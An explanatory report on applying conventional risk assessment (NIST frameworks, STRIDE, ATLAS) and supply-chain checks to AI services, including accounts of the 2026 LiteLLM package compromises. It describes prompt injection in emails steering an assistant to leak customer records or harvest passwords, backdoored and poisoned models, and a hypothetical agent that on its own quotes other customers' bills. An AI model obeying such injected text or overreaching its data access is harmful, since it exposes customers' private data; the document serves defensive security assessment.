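# Conventional Risk Assessment and AI-Enabled Threats Across Cloud and Supply Chains

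## What a security risk assessment does, and what an AI service is built from

A security risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a computer system, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Companies and public bodies use them to decide where to focus their limited security effort. They list what they have, identify who or what might damage it, look for weaknesses, estimate losses and choose countermeasures. The standard methods were developed for systems such as office networks and personnel databases, before large language models came into everyday business use.

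An AI service usually combines a model that someone else trained, software that outsiders maintain, machines rented from a cloud provider, and a stream of text from outside. A threat that enters through one part can cause damage in another. Specialists disagree about whether standard risk assessment methods, with some tailoring, can handle such threats. The answer depends on the details of how an assessment works and how the parts of an AI service connect.

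### The four layers of an AI service

A firm might use an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant reads each email and calls a language model through a gateway, which is software that routes requests to models and stores the keys needed to reach them. The gateway is an open-source package, whose code anyone can read and download. The firm adapted its model from one on a public hub, a website where developers share trained models, and runs the whole service on a rented cloud. To answer questions about orders and bills, the assistant also has an account that can read the customer database. This access makes it an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

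The service has four layers, each of which supplies something to the others.

| Layer | In the email assistant | What it passes to the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | The adapted model, the firm's instructions to it, the emails, the customer records | Replies, and requests to look up records |
| Cloud | Rented machines and storage, the database, the assistant's account | Computing power, and permission to read records |
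| Network | The links between mail server, gateway, model and database, and to the internet | Emails coming in, replies going out, keys in transit |
| Supply chain | The model from the hub, the gateway package, the cloud provider's service | Code, updates, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) |

When an email arrives, the assistant's software adds its text to the firm's standing instructions and sends both to the model. If the customer has asked about a bill, the model produces a request for the record. The software runs that request with the assistant's account, adds the record to the model's input and sends the reply the model writes. Within a few seconds, the software has run a database query shaped by a stranger's text and put a private record into an outgoing email.

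The model receives the firm's instructions and the customer's words in one stream, so it may follow instructions in an email as if the firm had written them. Such text is called prompt injection. A supply chain attack, such as tampering with the downloaded model or the gateway package, puts the fault in place before the first email arrives.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, divides a service differently, into four elements: environment, platform, model and data. The environment includes both the computing infrastructure and the network. The framework names the supply chain as a significant concern but has no separate element for it. A practical reason to give the supply chain its own layer is that, as Kressel and colleagues point out, most organisations will acquire large models from others, with little or no way to determine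 the risk of running them.

### The vocabulary of risk

Assessors' terms have fairly settled meanings. The definitions below follow the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which specialists call SP 800-30, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST wrote the guide for federal agencies and encourages private companies to consider using it too. As of March 2026, NIST listed no later revision.

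An asset is anything the organisation values, from a database to its reputation. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm the organisation through an information system, for example by disclosing data or disabling a service. NIST separates the source of a threat from the event because several sources can cause the same event. For example, an attacker, a careless administrator and a power cut can each take a server offline. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as a software flaw, a badly defined procedure or dependence on a particular supplier.

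Likelihood combines the chance that someone or something sets off the event with the chance that the event then does harm. Assessors score it from evidence and experience, and NIST warns against treating the score as a statistical likelihood. Impact is the size of the harm, and risk combines likelihood and impact.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. In a guide for small enterprises, NIST (2024) describes controls as countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, or that manage privacy risks. Confidentiality means keeping information from the wrong people, integrity means keeping it correct, and availability means keeping it within reach of those who need it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and somebody has to accept it, insure against it or plan for it.

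### One assessment from start to finish

NIST sets out four steps: prepare, conduct the assessment, communicate the results, and maintain the assessment over time.

The email firm prepares by defining the assessment's purpose, such as deciding whether the assistant should keep its access to the customer database. It sets the scope, the period (the coming year), the assumptions, the information sources and the scoring method. It also chooses whether to start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities, and NIST cautions that this choice can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified. An assessor who starts from the customer database will ask who can read it and soon find the assistant's account, but one who starts from a list of known software flaws may never notice the account, because it works as the firm intended.

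Conducting the assessment involves six tasks. The assessor first identifies the threat sources and rates hostile ones for capability, intent and targeting. Suppose the source is a moderately skilled criminal who targets any company with customer data worth selling. The assessor then identifies the events that such a source could cause. Many assessors use aids for this task, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, or ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In this example, the event is an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to collect other customers' records and put them in its reply.

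The third task is to find the vulnerabilities that the event would exploit. One is the model's tendency to follow instructions that arrive in an email. Another is an account that can read every record even though each email concerns a single customer. Known software flaws often have a published severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but an account with too much access has none, so the assessor must judge its severity without one. The same task covers what NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are circumstances that raise or lower the chance of harm. One example is the firm's need to accept mail from strangers, which it cannot easily change.

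Finally, the assessor scores likelihood, impact and risk. NIST's example tables use five levels, from very low to very high. Suppose the assessor rates the likelihood that someone will try the attack within the year as high, the likelihood that each attempt will do harm as moderate, and the impact of losing the whole database as high. The example tables then give a moderate overall likelihood and a moderate risk. The rows below combine invented judgements for the firm using NIST's tables.

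| Case | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it does harm | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant as built | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Prompt injection works more often than the firm assumed | High | High | High | High | High |
| The same, but the account opens only the sender's record | High | High | High | Low | Low |

Raising one judgement by one level turns a moderate risk into a high one. The rule for combining scores can have the same effect. NIST lets organisations use the larger of the two likelihoods, the smaller, or a weighted average, provided that they state which. Using the larger would make the risk in the first row high as well, on the same evidence. The levels are also wide, with moderate running from 21 to 79 on the 100-point version of the scale. Firms that want estimates in money can use quantitative methods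 such as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), though these too depend on judgement when data are scarce.

The last row of the table shows a control that lets the account open only the record matching the sender's address. Prompt injection still works, but it therefore yields little. Someone who forges a customer's address can still obtain that one customer's record, and the firm may decide to accept this residual risk.

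The assessor then reports the result, with the reasoning and the main uncertainties, to the people who must act on it. Afterwards the firm watches for changes in the threats, the system and its surroundings, and revises the assessment when they occur, for example when it adopts a new version of the model or gives the assistant a second database to read.

### The seven steps of the Risk Management Framework

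A risk assessment informs decisions, and NIST's Risk Management Framework, which US federal agencies generally follow, sets the order of those decisions over the life of a system. Its seven steps would run as follows in the email firm.

1. Prepare: the firm gives named people the job of managing risk and settles how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize: it rates the assistant, and the information that passes through it, by the harm that a failure would do.
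3. Select: it picks controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, on the basis of its risk assessment.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and records how it did so.
5. Assess: an assessor checks that the controls exist, operate as intended and produce the desired result.
6. Authorize: a senior official weighs the risk and decides whether the assistant may operate.
7. Monitor: the firm keeps watch on the controls and on the risks to the system.

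In the fifth step, Assess, the assessor tests controls. Despite the name, this differs from a risk assessment in the sense of SP 800-30, which can inform every step from categorising the system to monitoring it. The second revision of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* added the Prepare step, which is absent from the 2012 guide. Its tasks for the organisation as a whole are meant to ready the owners of individual systems for the work and to improve communication between them and senior leaders.

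The framework also reaches beyond the single system. A system can inherit controls, as the firm's assistant does when it relies on the cloud provider to guard the machines, and NIST says the framework establishes responsibility for inherited controls too. The guidance on system plans that NIST (2026) released on June 30 calls for a supply chain plan alongside the security and privacy plans. The announcement, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, links the contents of these plans, including those for cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM), to the framework's steps. Anyone who argues that conventional methods ignore suppliers therefore has to show that these provisions fall short in practice.

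ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on information security risk, sets out much the same process. An organisation establishes the context, identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, and then treats them, communicating and reviewing throughout. NIST wrote SP 800-30 to be consistent with ISO and IEC standards, partly so that organisations that must conform to both NIST and ISO/IEC standards do not have to do the work twice. Both documents assess risk by likelihood and impact, so a weakness in that method would affect users of either.

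### Attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and harmful acts by an agent

The phrase "AI-enabled threat" covers three situations that put pressure on different parts of an assessment.

An attack on AI is one in which the AI system is the target. Examples include prompt injection and poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Kressel and colleagues add the exploitation of automated decisions and the exposure of sensitive information. They note that if a model changes after exposure to private data, its owner must assume that the model now contains the data and that someone may be able to extract them. These attacks give the assessor new vulnerabilities to look for, some of them in places where ordinary software has none.

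An attack that uses AI may have an entirely conventional target. A criminal might have a model search the gateway's public code for flaws, or write convincing messages to the firm's staff. The weaknesses are familiar, but AI changes what the attacker can do. NIST's SP 800-30 lets organisations drop a threat event from consideration if they have identified no adversary able to carry it out. A firm that dropped a difficult attack on those grounds some years ago may need to restore it if AI tools now let less skilled people carry it out.

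An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose the firm tells its assistant to settle billing complaints quickly, and the assistant, without being asked, looks up what other customers paid and quotes their bills in its reply. The threat source has changed, because it is now the assistant itself. If a criminal's email steers the assistant into disclosing the same records, the criminal is the source, and the case belongs with attacks on AI even though the agent performs the act.

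### Three ways a framework can fail

An assessment may miss one of these threats for different reasons, which need different remedies. If the framework omitted the threat, the threat needs to be added to its list. If the framework treated linked threats separately, it needs a way to analyse them together. If the framework was sound but badly applied, the assessors need more time, skill or supervision, which a new framework would not supply.

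A security risk assessment could overlook a misbehaving AI agent. NIST SP 800-30 gives four example classes of threat source: hostile people, groups and states; people who make mistakes in their everyday duties; equipment and software that fail through age, exhausted resources or conditions beyond their design limits; and disasters or outages outside the organisation's control. An agent that reads records it should not read fits none of these well. An assessor could stretch the software failure class to include it, and NIST invites organisations to adapt the list. The gap is therefore in the examples rather than the procedure, but an assessor short of time may well use the examples unchanged.

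Kressel and colleagues similarly argue that current frameworks do not comprehensively address the risks of AI, and that assessors whose experience is with ordinary systems may miss AI-specific threats. Yet they supplement only three of the seven steps (Prepare, Select and Assess) and expect the assessment process to stay largely the same. That expectation is reasonable if the main problem is that assessors overlook threats, but harder to defend if they list every threat and still fail to see how one leads to another.

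An assessor who examined the email firm's risks separately would record that an outsider could tamper with the gateway package, that the gateway holds valuable keys, and that the assistant's account can read the whole database. Each entry might earn a moderate score. Together they could form an attack path, a sequence in which each step makes the next possible. The outsider could alter the package to steal the keys, then use the keys to reach the database. In a 2012 guide, NIST advised that studying how vulnerabilities could work together is more useful than studying them singly, and that several moderate risks can add up to a higher one. It also observed that traditional assessments concentrate on single information systems and tend to overlook exposure through the connections between them.

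The guide's working materials give less help with sequences of events. The template for hostile threats has one row per threat event, and the example tables combine scores for one event at a time. NIST allows an assessor to define a whole sequence as a single event. It also names techniques for tracing a sequence, such as attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal. It does not specify how to calculate the likelihood of a sequence from the likelihoods of its steps.

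Bad application is the easiest of the three failures to allege and often the hardest to rule out, because NIST recommends much that it does not require. It sets no specific requirements for the rigour, method or format of an assessment, and it lets an assessor limit the scope to the system alone, leaving out vulnerabilities in the controls that the system inherits. The email firm could assess its assistant this way, find nothing alarming, and later lose its database through a fault on the cloud provider's side, without its assessor having broken any rule. But the guide also describes a broader scope that includes inherited controls, so it is fairer to conclude that the firm applied a workable method too narrowly. The case against the framework is stronger when an assessor follows all of its advice and still has to borrow a method from elsewhere to see the connection.

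## Listing components and checking suppliers

The email firm has to know what it runs and whom it depends on before its assessor can look for threats. To find out, it draws a boundary around the system, lists the parts inside it and checks the companies and projects that supply them.

### Boundaries, inventories and supplier checks

A system boundary separates what the assessor examines directly from what the firm takes on trust. In NIST's Risk Management Framework, it encloses everything the senior official authorises. The email firm would probably draw it around the assistant's software, the adapted model, the standing instructions, the installed copy of the gateway and the assistant's database account. The cloud provider's machines, the model hub and the developers who maintain the gateway would fall outside. Because things outside can still damage the system, the assessor also records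 each connection that crosses the boundary, such as incoming mail and software updates.

The inventory lists the components within the assessment's scope. Assessors compile it from several sources because none is complete. The cloud provider's console shows rented machines and accounts, the package manager shows installed software, and a network scan shows which machines answer. Engineers may remember an experiment that somebody left running. Each entry usually gives the component's owner, its version and the data it holds.

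Customers check suppliers separately. They may send a questionnaire asking how the supplier encrypts stored data, how quickly it repairs serious flaws and when it would report a breach. Because suppliers write the answers themselves, customers often ask for outside evidence too. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an auditor found a working management system for information security. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion of a service company's controls. Both apply to a stated scope, which may leave out the product being sold, and neither involves an examination of each new release of a program.

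A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages inside a product. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said the list should include, at a minimum, each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationship to other components, as well as who made the list and when. If a package turns out to be dangerous, the customer can search the list instead of writing to every supplier.

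Such knowledge proved useful in May 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the package that the French AI company Mistral offers its customers. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway, could quickly tell that it was not affected because, according to its *Security Update* (2026), the gateway calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never installs the package.

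The other checks tend to miss open-source software. An engineer at the email firm installed the gateway package with a single command, so the firm has no contract with the gateway's developers and nobody is obliged to complete its questionnaire. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, a consultant's commentary, Neely (2026) similarly argues that companies designed procurement and audit for purchases from large suppliers, and that these processes can miss a risk that arrives in a routine update.

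### Why an AI system is harder to list

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to establish how much software an AI system depends on. They divide this software into four parts. Three cover stages in the life of a model: acquiring data, training the model, and combining it with prompts, document search and tools to serve users. The fourth is the software that the other three share, such as build systems, monitoring tools and containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run).

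To measure the software in a whole AI system, the researchers picked 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job in the system. They included a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages. Including indirect dependencies raises the count to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The true total is probably higher, since the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, though a single firm might run only a few of the 48. The proportions are more informative than the total. For each line in the chosen projects, there are nearly four more in the packages they depend on. Shared software accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the projects themselves, and a fault in it can affect data, training and live service at once.

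A software bill of materials can handle size alone, which is a familiar problem. The paper's more original argument concerns trained artefacts (model weights and anything derived from them). An engineer can work out what a script or configuration file will do by reading it, but reading weights reveals very little. Cesarano and Monperrus give three reasons why the usual supply chain checks fail on such files.

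**Non-determinism.** An outsider can check some ordinary programs by compiling the published source code and comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. If the outsider's copy matches the distributed one, nobody tampered with the program while building it. This comparison doesn't work for trained models, because processors finish their calculations in varying order and round the results slightly differently. These differences compound over millions of steps, so two untampered runs on the same machines produce different weights. If an attacker broke into the training cluster behind the email firm's base model and planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off, the firm could not detect it by repeating the training, even if it could afford to. The weights would not match, but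 an untampered model's weights would not have matched either.

Some components are behaviourally coupled, meaning that they work properly only in combination, but no file records this. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that developers train against one exact version of a base model, and its behaviour with any other version is undefined. A search index works only with the model that turned its documents into numbers, and a prompt may be written for replies in a particular format. Package managers block incompatible versions of ordinary software, but no such tool checks these pairings. When parts are mismatched, the system keeps running and gives worse answers, while its speed and error rates look normal.

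The change may also come from a supplier. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They add that customers could not select the earlier version. That claim is too broad, because some providers sell dated versions of their models, although customers can use a dated version only until the provider withdraws it. The risk for an assessor is that a filter tested against one model may work less well on its replacement, even though every name in the inventory stays the same.

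Developers can make a model by averaging the weights of several others, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. The new model inherits from every model used to make it, so tracing a fault means checking each of those models and the ones they were made from. Compressed copies make this harder because they often circulate under the original's name but behave slightly differently. Finding every model made from a faulty component can be harder still. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion images with captions. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the set where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could produce a full list of them.

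The paper bases its argument on the structure of AI systems and on known incidents. It does not measure how often an inventory misses a dangerous coupling or parent. The best-documented supply chain attack of 2026 involved none of the three obstacles.

### From a security scanner to Mercor's customers

LiteLLM's gateway often stores the API keys for models from many companies. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP reached it through Trivy, an open-source scanner developers use to find security flaws.

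Trend Micro, a security company, traced the start of the attack to late February, when an attacker stole an access token through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build system. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19, TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 release labels on a Trivy component to malicious code. Anyone who requested one of those versions by its label then received the attackers' code.

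LiteLLM's build system did not specify which version of the Trivy scanner to use. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two further mistakes that made this serious. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

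The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of the gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They searched the user's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent what they found to an address made to look like LiteLLM's. People could receive them without choosing to install LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a dependency. Users of the official container image were not affected, because its dependency list named exact versions. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) states that FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

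Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was among the victims. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors' conversations with Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the gang obtained the data, so a link to the stolen keys is likely but unproven. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action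 covered more than 40,000 people.

The table sets each step against what a typical inventory would probably have contained.

| Step | Boundary it crossed | What an ordinary inventory would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers replace Trivy's releases | From Aqua Security's code into LiteLLM's build system | At LiteLLM, perhaps Trivy's name; at LiteLLM's users, nothing |
| Trivy's malicious code reads the publishing credentials | From the security scan to the release process | The scanner and the credentials, as unrelated entries |
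| Attackers upload two versions to PyPI | From the public index onto users' machines | The gateway's name and version, if someone had updated the list that day |
| The gateway's malicious code copies keys | From one machine to cloud accounts and databases | The accounts, but seldom which machines held their keys |
| Mercor's data reaches Lapsus$, by an unknown route | From Mercor to the AI companies whose projects it served | At Meta, Mercor as a supplier, without the packages Mercor used |

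A good inventory would have helped mainly with the clean-up. Security databases soon listed the attack. OSV's entry, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identifies the gateway by a standard package address, which a program can match against a bill of materials. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) alerted an open-source security mailing list to this entry on March 25, the day after the malicious code ran. Many of the affected machines existed only while they built software, so a list of current machines would have missed them. LiteLLM therefore published scripts that search the logs of past build jobs for the two versions.

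Estimates of the damage come largely from companies that sell threat intelligence. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that one of them, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 stolen files. Of these, 118,829 were copies of data from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. Another, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that it may also be a count of files. The number of organisations is easier to believe and fits Mercor's "thousands".

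### What an AI bill of materials holds

An AI bill of materials extends the software list to models, datasets and hosted services. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for a model's type, training data, measured performance, intended uses and known limitations, as well as the usual name, version, supplier and fingerprint. The table below shows a short example for the email assistant, with invented entries. Most such lists don't include the information in the last column.

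| Component | Version and fingerprint | Supplier | Made from, or tied to | What it holds or can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model | Version 4, 7c1e… | The firm | Base model and training emails | Possibly details from the training emails |
| Base model | Revision 9b02… | A publisher on the hub | Two merged models; training data undisclosed | Nothing else |
| Training emails | Copy of March 1, 2026, 51fa… | The firm | Customers' past emails | Personal data |
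| Standing instructions | Version 12, c630… | The firm | Tested only with version 4 of the adapted model | The firm's refund rules |
| Gateway package | 2.4.1, e8d0… | An open-source project | 63 other packages, listed separately | Keys to the model |
| Database service | The provider gives none | The cloud provider | No entry | All customer records |
| Assistant's account | Permissions of May 12, 2026 | The firm | Database service | Every customer record |

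If attackers poisoned version 2.4.1 of the gateway, the firm could see from this list that it was exposed and which keys it had to change. Neely suggests that companies ask whether anyone could answer those two questions. The fingerprints matter because a name alone may later point to a different file, for instance when a stranger takes over the name of a deleted model. Gaps are also worth recording, since the assessor can see from an entry such as "Training data undisclosed" that the firm is relying on the publisher's word.

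Some of the couplings are now documented. An engineer about to install version 5 of the model would find a warning in the entry for the standing instructions, but could still install it because no common tool enforces such entries. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent of the lockfile, which package managers use to keep every dependency at an exact version. Their lockfile would fix the model, prompts, index and filters as one tested set, and software would reject a change that broke the set. This would be hardest to apply to a model that runs on the provider's machines, because the customer can neither keep a copy nor prevent a change.

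They also object that AI bills of materials describe single components without connecting them into a family tree. This objection applies more to practice than to the formats, since both CycloneDX and SPDX can link a model to its ancestors. The obstacle is getting suppliers to fill in the links. A supplier may have licensed its data on confidential terms, regard its training method as a trade secret, or fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. The email firm could list two merged parents for its base model only because the model's fictional publisher chose to name them.

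### What signatures and provenance records prove

A bill of materials is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, so suppliers can add cryptographic evidence. To sign a model, a developer computes the fingerprint of its files and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files were signed with that private key and have not changed since. A provenance record is a signed statement, usually from the build system, of the source code, inputs and steps that produced a file. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends model signing in its AI supply chain guidance.

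Both would have caught some attacks. If someone replaced the email firm's base model with another file in transit from the hub, the signature check would fail. The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, shows what they miss. Jensen and Wang (2026) reconstructed it from inside the company in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

On May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account, where it keeps its code, and carried all of the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to collect two engineers' tokens as well.

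The attacker then tried to point the release system at a malicious copy of the gateway's code. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token for each role. LiteLLM said its official pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21.

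A user who checked that signature would have found it valid. A provenance record that named only the official pipeline would also have looked normal. One that named the source code might have exposed the swap if somebody had compared the source with the expected address. Cesarano and Monperrus had warned that a hijacked build system produces valid signatures for malicious code. They gave the March attack as an example, but this seems to be wrong, since LiteLLM's evidence was that the attackers had bypassed the build system and uploaded files directly. The October attack, six months after their paper, fits their description much better.

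LiteLLM has since switched to keyless signing, starting with a version announced on November 15. The pipeline now proves its identity for each release, so there is no stored key to steal. But the October attacker made the official pipeline do the signing, and a keyless pipeline under the same control would probably have signed too.

Even an uncompromised pipeline does not guarantee how a model will behave, because the signature covers the weights whatever they contain. Research that Cesarano and Monperrus review found that poisoning a dataset gathered from the web could cost as little as $60, and that corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to install a backdoor in one type of image model. Other work produced a backdoored model that passed standard validation tests. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the resulting model, and its provenance record would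 still be accurate. The email assistant can be dangerous even without a backdoor, because prompt injection works just as well against a correctly signed model.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest ways to narrow the gap. Developers could use ordinary fingerprint checks for repeatable steps, such as preparing data and compressing weights, leaving only the training itself to be taken on trust. They could also compare repeated training runs statistically or have the processor certify what it ran, though neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs. All of these methods would show more reliably how a model was made, but whether it is safe to give the model a customer database depends on tests of its behaviour and limits on what its account can do.

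### Exposed services and ordinary mistakes

Inventories also omit services that nobody knows about. Small teams often set up their own model servers, and some leave them open to the internet. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, give three reasons why conventional scanners overlook these servers. First, many AI programs are too new to appear in the databases that scanners use to recognise software. Second, their version numbers are irregular. If a flaw affects every version below 2.3, a scanner cannot determine whether a program labelled "latest" or "b7824" has it. Third, web scanners mostly look for flaws in how a site handles input, but the worst problem with a model server is often that it requires no password. Yang and colleagues work at Tencent, which publishes a scanner designed to fill these gaps, so their account is also an argument for their own tool. However,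 the first two points are easy to check against any scanner's database.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning addresses at which an AI service answers. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the level of the web connection, which leaves about 36,000 without one. Some of those may check a key further inside the program, and others may be public on purpose. The sample consisted of services that were already exposed, so the count doesn't measure what share of all AI services are open. Mysterium also has a commercial interest in alarming figures because it sells software for protecting internet connections. The finding gives a firm good reason to scan its own addresses, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

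*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from the October attack. That count may exceed the number of affected organisations, because one company's build system may fetch the same package many times, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services and leave the owner to pay.

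Yang and colleagues describe the risks in this kind of software as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Both attacks on LiteLLM fit this description. The March attack depended on an unfixed version, a shared environment and long-lived passwords. The October attack depended on an unrevoked key, a token with far too many permissions and a relaxed approval rule. NIST's general catalogue already contains controls for component inventories, suppliers, credentials and access, so an assessor could have found all of these weaknesses without a theory of AI. This supports the view that existing frameworks mostly need to be applied better. That view is weaker for trained models, because a firm can follow every step and verify every signature without knowing what it has installed.

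## Identifying threats

Once the email firm has its inventory, its assessor can start working out what could go wrong. Security engineers call this threat modelling. A threat model describes a system and the ways an attacker could harm it. Engineers usually build one by drawing the system, then going over the drawing with a checklist or a catalogue of known attacks. They tend to find only the threats these sources cover, so a gap in the drawing or the list can hide a threat.

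### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The standard drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the firm's control. Processes are programs that act on data, data stores hold it, and data flows are arrows showing where it moves. Most engineers also mark trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between zones the firm trusts to different degrees.

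In the email firm's diagram, the customer is an external entity. The assistant's software, the gateway and the model are processes, while the standing instructions and the customer database are data stores. Arrows show the email going to the model, the customer's record leaving the database and the reply returning to the customer. The email and the reply both cross a trust boundary.

The assessor checks these elements against STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a kind of threat that violates a property the system should have.

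| Threat | Property at stake | Example in the email firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A criminal forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's bill |
| Tampering | Integrity | An outsider alters the gateway package or slips false emails into the training data |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | The database log shows only the assistant's account, so nobody can tell whose email led to a query |
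| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's record |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of very long emails uses up the firm's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's email gets the assistant to use database access that the stranger lacks |

STRIDE includes a guide to which threats apply to which elements. For example, a criminal might impersonate a customer, but is more likely to read, alter or block a database than to impersonate one. Even with this guide, the work can be slow. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) reviews nine established methods before proposing a new one, and notes that STRIDE produces an unmanageable number of threats for a large diagram, doesn't rank them, and depends on the quality of the diagram. These problems also arise with ordinary software.

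The email firm's diagram does not show the risk of prompt injection. The arrow from the customer to the assistant carries the text of an email, which the diagram treats as data, but the model may follow it as instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission systems for AI agents, therefore treats data and instructions as a single "task flow". The incoming arrow would need a second label, such as "possible instructions from anyone".

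An assessor could classify prompt injection as tampering, because the attacker corrupts the model's input, or as elevation of privilege, because the attacker uses the email to gain the assistant's access. The choice matters little, but thinking of the attack at all is harder. An assessor new to language models would have no reason to suspect it from an arrow marked "email text". *LLM in the Middle* (2025) addresses this by keeping all six STRIDE categories and reinterpreting each one for language models. That they can be adapted this way is one reason to tailor STRIDE instead of replacing it.

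### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE maintains two catalogues where assessors can look up attacks they haven't thought of. One of them, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, such as stealing credentials or moving from one machine to another. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems.

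ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI. MITRE (2021) listed 16 tactics and 30 techniques when the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, with 14 of the tactics copied from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* lists about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, still under 16 tactics. The two tactics unique to ATLAS are AI model access and AI attack staging. The first describes how much access an attacker can gain to a model, from sending it questions over the internet to holding its weights. The second covers preparation, such as building a backdoor or practising on a substitute model.

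Many attacks use techniques from both catalogues. Suppose a criminal sends an email instructing the assistant to search customer records for passwords, and the assistant finds one for the firm's cloud account that an engineer pasted into a support note. ATLAS includes prompt injection, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, shows that it also includes harvesting credentials through an agent's tools and using those tools to send data out. Logging in to the cloud account with the stolen password falls under ATT&CK, which lists the use of valid accounts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining the catalogues this way when testers plan a mock attack, with ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the surrounding intrusion.

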